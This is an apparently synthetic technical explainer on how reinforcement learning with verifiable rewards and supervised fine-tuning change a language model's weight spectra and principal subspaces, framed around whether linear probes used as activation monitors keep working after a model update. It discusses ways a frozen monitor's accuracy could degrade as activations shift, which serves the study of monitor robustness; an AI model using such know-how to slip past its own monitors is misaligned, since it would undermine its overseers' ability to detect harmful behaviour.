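# What reinforcement learning changes in a language model's weight matrices, and whether probes trained on the base model still work

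## Background: weight matrices, singular values, fine-tuning and probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a language model's input or output from the model's activations, the vectors it computes internally as it processes text. Developers use probes as monitors, for instance to flag harmful requests. Monitors that work on the text itself can add considerable delay and computation (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). But each probe is fitted to one model's activations, and operators often keep a monitor fixed while they update the model, according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026).

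Suppose someone has trained a probe on a base model, and the model then goes through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains it on its own outputs, scored by an automatic check such as whether the final answer is correct. The probe's owner wants to know whether to keep it. Refitting it means collecting labelled prompts again, extracting the new model's activations and fitting again. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives this effort as the reason to reuse probes. Comparing the weights before and after training requires none of these steps, and it looks promising because Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that RLVR leaves the singular values of a model's weight matrices nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example outputs,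 changes them more. This finding does not by itself establish whether the probe still works.

*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses "base" for the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from which the reinforcement-learning stage starts. That checkpoint may come straight from pretraining, or may already have gone through SFT or an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

### Weight matrices in a transformer

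A weight matrix W is a table of learned numbers that turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every token (a word or part of a word) has a vector called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this vector as a sum that starts with the token's embedding. Each layer takes a linear projection of the vector as input and adds its output back to the vector.

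A layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens, using four matrices. The query and key matrices, Q and K, turn each token's vector into a query and a key, and the dot products between queries and keys determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The value matrix, V, computes the information to pass along, and the output matrix, O, maps the result back into the residual stream. The MLP processes each token separately. In many current models it has three matrices, called "up", "gate" and "down". The up and gate matrices both map the token's vector into a wider space. The model applies a nonlinear function to the gate matrix's output and multiplies the result entry by entry with the up matrix's output. The down matrix then maps the product back to the original width.

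So only O and down add directly to the residual stream. A change in Q or K affects the stream indirectly, by changing which tokens attention mixes. A probe applied to the stream after layer 16 reads the sum of the embedding and the contributions of all sixteen layers.

### The singular value decomposition

Any matrix W factors as W = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition (SVD). The columns of V are perpendicular input directions of length one. The columns of U are perpendicular output directions, also of length one. Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values, which are non-negative and by convention stand in descending order. Applying W then amounts to three steps: measure how much of the input lies along each input direction, multiply each amount by its singular value, and send the result out along the matching output direction. A singular value is a gain. (The V of the decomposition has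 nothing to do with the value matrix V of attention.)

The simplest case is a 2×2 diagonal matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). It multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1, and its input and output directions are the coordinate axes. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (3, 0) also multiplies the first coordinate by 3, but then swaps the two coordinates. It sends almost every input to a different place than the first matrix does, yet its singular values are also 3 and 1. The two matrices have the same list of singular values, called the spectrum, because the spectrum records how much a matrix stretches its inputs along each direction, but not the directions themselves.

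Real weight matrices have thousands of singular values, and researchers often look only at the k largest. The singular vectors for these k values are called the principal directions, and all their linear combinations form the top-k subspace. Each matrix has one such subspace on the input side and one on the output side.

Papers on this topic often use two measures of a matrix's size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. The operator norm is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. For the diagonal example, the Frobenius norm is √10, about 3.16, and the operator norm is 3.

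Both norms also apply to the update ΔW, the matrix after training minus the matrix before it. The operator norm of ΔW is the most the matrix's output can change for an input of length one. In the example above, the update that turns the diagonal matrix into the other one has rows (−3, 1) and (3, −1). Its Frobenius norm is about 4.47, which is larger than the original matrix's, even though the two matrices have the same singular values.

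The update, ΔW, has its own singular values, which are easy to confuse with those of W. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, ΔW has one notably large singular value followed by a long tail that falls off almost linearly. This doesn't show how far the singular values of W itself have moved, so finding a "low-rank update" is different from finding a "preserved spectrum".

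### Reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and KL divergence

RLVR takes its name from *Tulu 3* (2024), a post-training project that replaced the learned reward model of earlier methods with a verification function. The model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) samples several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of better answers and lowers the probability of worse ones. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, weights each answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and one correct answer out of four, the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the question contributes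 no gradient. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a variant that filters out such questions. Both algorithms also clip the objective, so that a token stops contributing once its probability has moved in the rewarded direction by more than a set proportion, often 20%, since the answers were sampled. DAPO raises the limit on increases to 28%.

The usual measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers y drawn from the new policy π, where π₀ is the starting policy and x is the question. If a model gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each before training, and 0.9 and 0.1 after, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.37 (in natural logarithms). Inverting the ratio and averaging over the old policy's answers gives about 0.51, so the direction matters when comparing papers.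 The original GRPO includes a KL penalty as a separate term in its training objective, outside the reward and the advantage. DAPO drops the penalty, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists several other reasoning models whose developers did the same.

SFT has no sampling step and no check. It raises the probability of a fixed set of outputs, which people or another model wrote in advance. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

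- SFT: −E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from the fixed examples.
- Reinforcement learning: −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], with y drawn from the model itself and A the advantage.

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) train on outputs from different sources, and only reinforcement learning uses negative weights, which push probability away from bad answers. In experiments, reinforcement learning moved the policy less in KL divergence than SFT did, even without an explicit penalty. KL divergence here measures change in output probabilities, which can stay the same while the model's weights change a good deal.

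Models often go through both kinds of training, one after the other. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for instance, was trained with SFT on a stronger model's outputs, and several of the RLVR runs in *The Path Not Taken* start from it.

### The linear probe

A linear probe takes an activation vector h and computes the score w·h + b. The weight vector w has one number for each coordinate of h, and b is an offset. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b using labelled examples, often by logistic regression, so that, for example, harmful prompts get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. Tsatsos takes h from the residual stream after one layer and averages it over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Depending on the model, h has between 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates. The probe reduces these to a single score, which doesn't change if the activation moves any distance perpendicular to w.

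The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Suppose two harmful prompts score 2.1 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.9 and −1.3. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

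AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If training raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would flag more prompts. A high AUC also doesn't prove that the probe tracks the intended property, since it may instead detect something that correlates with that property in the test data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even an AUC of 0.998 need not mean that a probe identifies malicious content.

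Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tests whether a probe still works after the model is updated. Duan fits a probe on the base model's activations at some layer, freezes it, runs the updated model on the same held-out prompts, and subtracts the old AUC from the new one. Duan counts a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and an AUC below 0.70 as an operational failure regardless of the probe's original AUC. The updates in the benchmark are quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and fine-tuning with small added matrices called adapters. The benchmark does not include RLVR, so its results alone do not settle whether probes still work after RLVR.

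### Three claims about the weights

People who say that RLVR "barely changes" a model may have any of three things in mind.

**Many parameters do not change.** In the checkpoints from *The Path Not Taken*, between 36% and 92% of parameters (individual entries of the weight matrices) were the same before and after RLVR. This percentage depends partly on the precision at which the weights are stored.

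**The singular values hardly change.** This concerns the gains of each matrix and ignores where the matrix sends anything.

**The principal directions hardly rotate.** This claim covers only the top-k subspaces, on the input side, the output side or both. Most of a large matrix's singular directions are outside the top k.

*The Path Not Taken* makes all three claims about RLVR, and they are easy to run together. They are logically separate all the same, as small changes to the diagonal matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) make plain:

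| New matrix (rows) | Entries changed | Singular values | Rotation of the top output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0), (0, 1) | 1 of 4 | 6 and 1 | 0° |
| (2.95, −0.17), (0.52, 0.98) | 4 of 4 | 3 and 1 | 10° |
| (0, 1), (3, 0) | 4 of 4 | 3 and 1 | 90° |

A sparse update to a weight matrix doesn't necessarily preserve its singular values, since changing a single entry can double the largest one. An update that does preserve them can still change every entry.

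None of the three is a claim about activations. The activation that a probe reads depends on the input text, all the matrices in the layers up to that point and the nonlinear steps between them. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, by rotating every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Those matrices would keep exactly the same singular values, and the KL divergence would be zero. A probe trained before the rotation could still fail completely, because its w would point in the old direction. I know of no one who thinks RLVR does anything like this, and such a rotation would be visible in the principal directions. But small rotations and sparse changes can also add up over many layers, and the resulting change in the activation, Δh, may or may not lie along w. For a given input, the probe's score changes by w·Δh,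 and finding Δh requires running both models on that input.

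## How change in a spectrum is measured, and what size of change to expect

Comparing weight matrices requires only the two checkpoints. Each matrix is W₀ before training and W₊ = W₀ + ΔW after it. Researchers compute the SVD of both, then compare the singular values and the principal directions separately. Interpreting the differences requires knowing the most that an update the size of ΔW could move the singular values and directions, and how far a random update of that size would move them.

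### Spectral drift

Let σ(W) be the spectrum of W. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues measure drift with the normalized spectral shift (NSS):

NSS = ‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖₂ / ‖σ(W₀)‖₂

For a list of numbers, ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares, so the denominator equals the Frobenius norm of W₀, and the NSS is the drift as a fraction of that norm. If the singular values go from 10 and 1 to 10.1 and 1, the NSS is 0.1/√101, or about 1%.

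A low NSS can mean that the whole update was small. It can also mean that a sizeable update went almost entirely into the directions. To tell these apart, Zhu and colleagues, in *ISO*, also divide the drift by the size of the update:

ρ = ‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖₂ / ‖ΔW‖_F

This ratio lies between 0 and 1. Doubling a small update roughly doubles the NSS but usually barely changes ρ. *ISO* also computes a pooled ρ for a whole model by summing the squared drifts over all matrices, dividing by the sum of the squared update sizes, and taking the square root. Matrices with large updates therefore count for more than they would in a plain average of ρ across matrices.

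The numerator has an exact geometric meaning. Take all the matrices that share W₀'s singular values, whatever their directions. *ISO* calls this set the fixed-spectrum family of W₀ and proves that the Frobenius distance from W₊ to its nearest member is exactly ‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖₂. The proof is short. Every member Z has the same Frobenius norm as W₀, so

‖W₊ − Z‖_F² = ‖W₊‖_F² + ‖W₀‖_F² − 2⟨W₊, Z⟩,

where ⟨W₊, Z⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The nearest Z is the one that makes this sum largest. By von Neumann's trace inequality, the sum can't exceed Σ σₖ(W₊)σₖ(W₀), and the matrix with W₊'s singular vectors and W₀'s singular values reaches that limit. Substituting the limit gives Σ (σₖ(W₊) − σₖ(W₀))², which is the squared drift.

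So if ρ is 0.03, one could put the old singular values back into the trained matrix by moving it only 3% as far as training did. ρ compares distances between matrices, so the effect on the model's behaviour could be larger or smaller than 3%.

### Principal angles

To compare directions, let U₀,ₖ be the matrix whose columns are the first k output directions of W₀, and U₊,ₖ the same for W₊. The principal angles between the two top-k subspaces are the angles θ₁, …, θₖ with

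cos θᵢ = σᵢ(U₀,ₖᵀU₊,ₖ)

The dot products of every old direction with every new one form a k×k table, and each singular value of that table converts to an angle. The input side works the same way with V in place of U. When k is 1, the formula gives the ordinary angle between two lines.

The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and the process repeats until there are k angles. If all the angles are zero, the subspaces coincide, and if the largest is 90°, some direction in the old subspace is perpendicular to the entire new one. Unrelated subspaces of a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 4096-dimensional space, even the smallest angle is about 76°.

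Principal angles don't detect movement of the singular vectors within the subspace they span. The earlier matrices with rows (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), (3, 0) have the same spectrum, and their principal angles at k = 2 are all zero because both top-2 subspaces are the whole plane. A matrix can therefore change a good deal and still pass both the singular-value and principal-angle tests.

### How far an update can move them

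The classical theorems on this question are much older than language models, and Stewart (1990) surveyed them in *Perturbation Theory for the Singular Value Decomposition*. For singular values the answer is simple. Weyl's inequality limits the movement of each one to the operator norm of the update:

|σₖ(W₊) − σₖ(W₀)| ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ for every k

Mirsky's theorem extends this to a class of norms, as Wang (2024) sets out in *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations*. With the Frobenius norm it becomes ‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖₂ ≤ ‖ΔW‖_F, which is why ρ can't exceed 1. Both bounds hold for any matrix and any update. For a training run, ΔW is the difference between the first and last checkpoints, whatever path training took between them.

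Any training with a small enough update, including SFT, therefore preserves the spectrum. A large update can also leave the singular values unchanged, so a preserved spectrum doesn't imply that the update was small.

Directions are less stable. Wedin's theorem limits the largest principal angle, θₖ, on either side of the matrix:

sin θₖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ(W₀) − σₖ₊₁(W₊))

The denominator is the gap between the singular values just inside and just outside the top k, and it must be positive. The narrower this gap, the more a small update can rotate the subspace.

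The gap in this formula is the old matrix's kth singular value minus the new matrix's (k+1)th. *The Path Not Taken*, whose theory of RLVR builds on these bounds, uses the gap within W₀ alone, which is nearly correct for small updates but can fail for larger ones. For example, suppose W₀ is the diagonal matrix diag(2, 1) and the update has rows (−0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3). The update's operator norm, ‖ΔW‖₂, is about 0.42 and W₀'s gap is 1, which would limit the rotation to about 25°. The actual rotation is about 28°, because the update also narrows the gap. *Spectral Methods for Data Science*, a 2020 monograph, gives a version that subtracts ‖ΔW‖₂ from W₀'s gap before dividing. This version doesn't require the new matrix's singular values, and it always holds when ‖ΔW‖₂ is smaller than W₀'s gap.

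The largest angle can also misrepresent the subspace as a whole. *An exact sin Θ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* (Lyu and Wang, 2020) shows that singular vectors with larger singular values deviate less from the original top-k subspace. The bound for the jth vector depends on the gap between σⱼ and σₖ₊₁, which is widest for the top vector. A large maximum angle may therefore come from a few directions near the cut-off, while the leading ones have hardly moved.

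### Three small updates

The following 2×2 examples add 0.1 either to both off-diagonal entries or to the first diagonal entry. The rotation is how far the top singular vector turns.

| W₀ | Where 0.1 is added | New singular values | NSS | ρ | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(10, 1) | both off-diagonal entries | 10.001 and 0.999 | 0.016% | 1.1% | 0.64° |
| diag(10, 1) | first diagonal entry | 10.1 and 1 | 1.0% | 100% | 0° |
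| diag(1.01, 1) | both off-diagonal entries | 1.105 and 0.905 | 9.5% | 95% | 44° |

All three updates have an operator norm of 0.1, so by Weyl's inequality each singular value can move by at most 0.1. Adding 0.1 to the first diagonal entry of diag(10, 1) moves the first singular value by the full 0.1, because it strengthens an existing connection from an input direction to its matching output direction. The off-diagonal update to the same matrix connects the first input direction to the second output direction, and the second input direction to the first output direction. This rotates the singular vectors slightly and moves each singular value by only about 0.001, roughly 0.1² divided by the gap of 9 between the singular values.

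Wedin's bound is almost exact for that off-diagonal update. The gap is about 9.001, so the sine of the angle is at most 0.0111, which again gives 0.64°.

With diag(1.01, 1), the same update is ten times as large as W₀'s gap. Dividing the update's size by that gap gives a limit of 10 on the sine of the rotation angle, which is vacuous because a sine never exceeds 1. Wedin's own gap, which uses the new second singular value, is about 0.105 and gives a limit of 72° on the angle, which is valid but barely informative. The singular values also move nearly as far as Weyl's inequality allows, even though the update's diagonal entries are zero. When the gap between singular values is smaller than the update, updates no longer divide neatly into those that turn directions and those that change gains.

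### Why researchers compare subspaces

A matrix does not fully determine its individual singular vectors. Flipping the signs of an input direction and its output direction together leaves the matrix unchanged. If two singular values are exactly equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane spanned by their input directions can replace them, as long as the output directions change to match.

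Comparing individual singular vectors is almost as misleading when their singular values are nearly equal as when they are exactly equal. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* gives the example of diag(1 + ε, 1 − ε) changing into the matrix with rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1). The top singular vector turns by 45° for any ε > 0, though the plane spanned by the two singular vectors stays the same. With ε = 0.001, the singular values are 1.001 and 0.999 both before and after, and the output for an input of length one changes by at most about 0.0014. Tracking the top vector alone would therefore show a large rotation in a matrix whose output has barely changed.

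Comparing subspaces avoids this problem, provided that the measure doesn't depend on which vectors represent each subspace. Principal angles meet this condition, and so does the difference between the projection matrices U₀,ₖU₀,ₖᵀ and U₊,ₖU₊,ₖᵀ. The operator norm of that difference equals the sine of the largest principal angle. Subtracting U₀,ₖ from U₊,ₖ doesn't meet the condition, because the two matrices can differ even when their columns span the same subspace.

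A bound on the top-k subspace still depends on the choice of k, because it needs a gap, though only between σₖ and σₖ₊₁. A bound on a single vector needs clear gaps on both sides of its singular value, according to *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016). In a large matrix, even the gap between σₖ and σₖ₊₁ can be tiny. If 4096 singular values were evenly spaced between 0 and 10, neighbouring ones would be about 0.0024 apart, and Wedin's bound would give no useful guarantee for an update with an operator norm much above that. One can still measure the angles, but a large angle may again reflect nearly equal values of σₖ and σₖ₊₁.

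In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues base their formal comparisons on subspaces and skip any cutoff k where σₖ equals σₖ₊₁ in either checkpoint. They also plot the angle between the old and new vectors of each rank as a rough check. The drift is still well defined when singular values coincide, because although there may be several nearest matrices with the old spectrum, they are all equally far away.

### What a random update would do

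Suppose ρ is 2% after training. We can't conclude that something in the training protects the singular values until we know what ρ an update with no preferred direction would produce. Such an update is called isotropic, and a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with equal variance is an example.

The calculation is easiest in W₀'s own coordinates. The matrix U₀ᵀΔWV₀, with both sets of singular vectors extended to full bases, contains the same update as ΔW and has the same Frobenius norm. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount by which the update strengthens the connection from input direction j to output direction i. To first order, meaning that one ignores terms that shrink with the square of the update, each singular value changes by the matching diagonal entry:

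σₖ(W₊) ≈ σₖ(W₀) + uₖᵀΔWvₖ

Here uₖ and vₖ are the kth output and input directions of W₀. The off-diagonal entries rotate these directions and affect singular values only at second order, as in the example with diag(10, 1). This approximation assumes the singular values are distinct and positive.

A matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns has d_out·d_in entries, of which q = min(d_out, d_in) lie on the diagonal. An isotropic update spreads its squared norm evenly across the entries on average, so the diagonal's share is q/(d_out·d_in). For a 4096×4096 matrix, that share is 1/4096, or about 0.024%. The ratio of the norms themselves, ρ, is the square root of this share, which is 1/64, or about 1.6%. For a 16384×4096 matrix, ρ is 1/128, or about 0.8%.

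A ρ of 2% is therefore close to what chance produces in a matrix of this size, because there are far more ways to rotate a large matrix's singular vectors than to change its singular values. A low ρ alone is not evidence that training avoids changing the singular values.

To correct for this, *ISO* divides the diagonal's actual share by the share expected from an isotropic update:

κ_spec = (d_out·d_in / q) · ‖diag(U₀ᵀΔWV₀)‖₂² / ‖ΔW‖_F²

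For an isotropic update, κ_spec equals 1 on average. A value far below 1 would mean that the update changes the singular values much less than an isotropic update of the same size, and a value far above 1 would mean that it changes them much more. The maximum is the larger of the matrix's two dimensions, so 4096 for a 4096×4096 matrix. *ISO* reports values near 1 after RLVR and far higher values after SFT, which suggests that SFT, rather than RLVR, needs a special explanation.

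Chance variation in κ_spec is small for large matrices. For an isotropic update, its standard deviation is about √(2/q), or 0.02 when q is 4096. A value of 1.3 would therefore be clearly above chance, but still far below the maximum.

A κ_spec near 1 also doesn't mean that an update is random. Changing a single entry of W₀ is far from random, but if the singular vectors are spread evenly over their coordinates, this change also puts about q/(d_out·d_in) of its squared norm on the diagonal, so κ_spec is again near 1.

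The link between κ_spec and the actual drift holds only for small updates. The off-diagonal update to diag(1.01, 1) has a κ_spec of 0 but a ρ of 95%. The effect is milder in large matrices. An isotropic update with a tenth of the Frobenius norm of a 4096×4096 matrix W₀ is almost perpendicular to W₀, so by Pythagoras it raises the matrix's Frobenius norm by about 0.5%. This requires the singular values to grow, which makes ρ 5% or more instead of the 1.6% expected for a small update. Because a larger update can have a higher ρ just from its size, comparing the ρ of a small RLVR update with that of a large SFT update could be misleading. The average κ_spec of an isotropic update, by contrast, is 1 at any size.

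### The same calculation for principal directions

One can work out in the same way how much of a random update should involve the principal directions. For a 4096×4096 matrix and the top 64 directions on each side, the update divides into three parts:

| Part of the update | Share of squared norm | First-order effect on the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| From top 64 input to top 64 output directions | 0.024% | changes their singular values and mixes them with one another |
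| Between the top 64 on one side and the rest on the other | 3.1% | rotates the top-64 subspaces |
| From the remaining input to the remaining output directions | 96.9% | none |

The top block's share is (64/4096)², or about 0.024%, which equals the diagonal's share only because 64² = 4096. Almost 97% of a random update lies outside the principal directions on both sides, so evidence that training avoids them would have to show a top-block share well below 0.024%, or a smaller rotation than a random update of the same size causes.

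The rotation also depends on how the update is spread across directions. A 4096×4096 Gaussian update spreads over thousands of directions, so its operator norm is only about 3% of its Frobenius norm. For a rank-one update, the two norms are equal. At the same Frobenius norm, Wedin's bound therefore allows a rank-one update to rotate a subspace about 32 times as far as a Gaussian one, as long as the angles are small.

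For random noise, Wang proves a tighter bound than Wedin's. It divides the noise's full operator norm by σₖ, which is often much larger than the gap, and divides only a smaller term by the gap. The proof assumes Gaussian noise and an original matrix of low rank. Neither assumption fits RLVR well. Trained weight matrices generally have full rank, and *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* found that one singular value of ΔW stands out, which would be very unlikely in Gaussian noise. It is more direct to add a random matrix with the same Frobenius norm as ΔW to W₀ and measure how far a given subspace rotates.

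## What checkpoints show after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues measured spectral drift and rotation in three models that had both SFT and RLVR checkpoints. Eight months later, *ISO*, which shares several authors with that paper, quantified the difference between SFT and RLVR. Its results also weaken the idea that RLVR protects the spectrum, because the RLVR updates are so small, and the matrices so large, that a random update of the same size would have preserved the spectrum about as well.

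### The first comparisons

The three models in *The Path Not Taken* went through different training sequences:

- **Qwen3-8B:** The developers applied SFT to the base model, then RLVR to the result.
- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:** This model is itself the product of SFT. RLVR then ran for over 3,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.
- **Qwen3-14B:** One copy of the base model went through SFT and another through reinforcement learning. The two ended with similar maths scores.

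For each model, Zhu and colleagues plotted the spectrum and principal angles of an example layer, then the largest principal angle and normalized spectral shift (NSS) of every layer. After RLVR, the singular values barely change and the top-k subspaces rotate little. SFT produces more drift and more rotation. The paper reports these results only as curves, described in phrases such as "consistently small" and "substantially larger". The curves show that SFT moved the weights further than RLVR did, but they don't show whether RLVR moved them less than a random update would.

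The largest principal angle is better evidence that RLVR is stable than that SFT is unstable, because a large angle may come from only a few directions near the cutoff k.

The Qwen3-14B pair is the most informative of the three because both copies started from the same weights and reached similar maths scores, so neither the starting point nor a difference in maths performance can explain the contrast. The size of the updates still could, because two models can reach the same score with updates of very different sizes, and under Weyl's inequality a larger update can move the singular values further.

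Zhu and colleagues then looked beyond maths and code, at six agents that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning for tasks such as web research, software engineering and online shopping. They also examined two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one trained with DPO and one with SimPO. Both methods use pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no automatic check of correctness. In these checkpoints too, the spectra stayed nearly identical to the base model's, and the top-k subspaces rotated only slightly. So training without verifiable rewards can also preserve the spectrum. This part of the study didn't compare against SFT checkpoints, and for the agents the plots show one example matrix, the output matrix O of the second layer.

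### How far the singular values moved

*ISO* returns to the long run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and compares the SFT that turned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B into that model with the RLVR that followed. It measures the changes in each stage relative to that stage's starting checkpoint.

After more than 3,000 RLVR updates, the NSS was about 0.01% in the layers that Zhu and colleagues analysed. In a matrix with a Frobenius norm of 50, the vector of singular values would have moved a distance of about 0.005. For the SFT stage, the NSS was 100 to 1,000 times higher, roughly 1% to 10%.

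The ratio ρ divides the drift by the size of the update instead of the size of the weights, and it differs less between the stages. Its average over matrices was about 2% for RLVR and 32% for SFT. The pooled value for RLVR, which counts large updates more heavily, was 3%.

Dividing the NSS by ρ gives the size of the update relative to the weights, which *ISO* does not discuss. It is between 0.3% and 0.5% for RLVR, depending on the value of ρ used, and between 3% and 30% for SFT. These are rough estimates from averages, but they show that SFT moved the weights many times further overall, in addition to putting a larger share of its movement into the singular values.

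The weights could also have changed more during training and then moved back before the final checkpoint. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR and saved the weights every 10 updates, up to update 190. The mean NSS stayed below 0.002% throughout and ρ averaged about 1.6%, so the saved checkpoints show no large temporary change. This run was much shorter than the one on the 1.5B model, so it provides little evidence about what happens during a run of 3,000 updates.

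*ISO* plots the angle between the old and new singular vectors at each rank, a rough check for rotation. After RLVR, the angles are small and change smoothly from rank to rank. After SFT, many approach 90°. The plots are consistent with the rotation results in *The Path Not Taken*, but SFT's larger update also makes neighbouring singular values more likely to swap order, and we can't tell from the plots how much of the apparent rotation comes from these swaps.

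### Whether RLVR avoids changing the spectrum

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues proposed that the pretrained model's geometry steers RLVR's updates into "spectrum-preserving" subspaces. If so, RLVR should change the singular values less than an isotropic update of the same size would. κ_spec, which averages 1 for an isotropic update, tests this prediction.

For the 1.5B model, *ISO* reports mean κ_spec between 1.02 and 1.35 for the RLVR stage and between 89 and 1,364 for the SFT stage, depending on the type of matrix. RLVR put about as much of its update into changing singular values as would be expected by chance, or slightly more. Zhu and colleagues see no strong additional suppression of such changes, which narrows the earlier paper's interpretation of the same phenomenon.

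One can make the same comparison with ρ, using only the matrix sizes. For a small isotropic update, ρ is about 1/√m, where m is the matrix's larger dimension. In the 1.5B model, m is 1,536 for the four attention matrices and 8,960 for the three MLP matrices, so the expected values are 2.6% and 1.1%. The average over the seven matrices is 1.9%, close to the 2% that *ISO* measured. For Qwen3-4B, the same calculation gives about 1.4%, compared with a measured 1.6%.

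So whatever keeps the updates small is enough to explain why the singular values barely change. If an update's norm is 0.4% of the weights' norm and 2% of that distance goes into the singular values, the NSS is 0.008%, close to the observed 0.01%.

κ_spec has a blind spot, however. It counts every singular value equally, and the top 64 make up only about 4% of the 1,536 in an attention matrix such as O. An update could leave those 64 exactly where they were, behave randomly everywhere else, and still have a κ_spec of about 0.96. The measurements therefore count against a general tendency to protect the spectrum. They don't rule out a tendency to avoid the principal directions in particular, which is a separate claim.

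### SFT and RLVR from the same 14B model

In the 1.5B comparison, SFT trained a maths model to imitate a stronger reasoning model, and RLVR then refined the result. A different training order might have changed the contrast between the two methods.

To remove this difference, Zhu and colleagues compared two public checkpoints descended from Qwen2.5-14B, one produced by SFT on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) and the other by RLVR. They compared only the seven types of attention and MLP matrices, so changes to the tokenizer or configuration could not affect the result.

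The contrast between RLVR and SFT remained. The NSS was about 0.0006% after RLVR, while after SFT it was about 1% for most types of matrix and about 40% for O. Mean κ_spec was 1.9 after RLVR (1.4 to 3.2 across types) and 873 after SFT (117 to 4,810, with O again the highest).

A κ_spec of 1.9 is well above what would occur by chance in matrices this large. The 14B RLVR update therefore did not avoid the singular values, but changed them somewhat more than a random update would. According to *ISO*, κ_spec differed most from 1 in the earliest layers.

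The table shows the results from all five training stages in *ISO*. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the NSS divided by ρ, or by √(κ_spec/m) where the paper gives no ρ.

| Training stage | NSS | Mean κ_spec, by matrix type | Implied size of update, relative to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1.5B | roughly 1–10% | 89–1,364 | 3–30% |
| RLVR, 1.5B, over 3,000 updates | about 0.01% | 1.02–1.35 | 0.3–0.5% |
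| RLVR, 4B, up to 190 updates | below 0.002% | order of 1 | about 0.1% or less |
| SFT, 14B | about 1%; up to 40% for O | 117–4,810 | about 6%; about 40% for O |
| RLVR, 14B | about 0.0006% | 1.4–3.2 | about 0.04% |

For the 14B pair, one can also estimate how much of the contrast comes from the size of the updates and how much from their direction. To first order, the NSS is the relative size of the update multiplied by √(κ_spec/m). After SFT, κ_spec averages about 217 across the six matrix types other than O. The RLVR value is 1.9, so direction accounts for a factor of about √(217/1.9) ≈ 11. The NSS is about 1,700 times higher after SFT than after RLVR, so the remaining factor of roughly 150 must come from SFT's larger update.

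This calculation also allows a rough comparison at equal update size, because multiplying the whole SFT update by a small constant leaves κ_spec unchanged. If the SFT update were shrunk to the size of the RLVR update, it would still move the singular values about 11 times as far as the RLVR update does. The two updates therefore do differ in direction, but this accounts for far less of the difference in drift than size does.

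A scaled-down SFT update can differ from the update a shorter SFT run would have produced, because training may move the weights in different directions early and late. It would be better to save SFT checkpoints throughout training and compare RLVR with the one whose update has the same Frobenius norm. Neither *The Path Not Taken* nor *ISO* matches its SFT and RLVR checkpoints in this way.

### Whether SFT mainly rescales the matrices

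Zhu and colleagues describe the SFT stage of the 1.5B model as a "substantial spectral contraction", meaning that the singular values shrank. SFT's κ_spec may be high simply because SFT multiplied whole matrices by a factor slightly below 1, but the paper doesn't test this.

If training replaces W₀ with 0.99W₀, every singular value falls by 1% and the singular vectors stay the same. The update, −0.01W₀, is diagonal in the basis of W₀'s singular vectors, so all of its squared norm goes into changing singular values, and κ_spec takes its maximum value, m. For a matrix whose larger dimension is 1,536, κ_spec would be 1,536 whether the matrix shrank by 1% or by a millionth.

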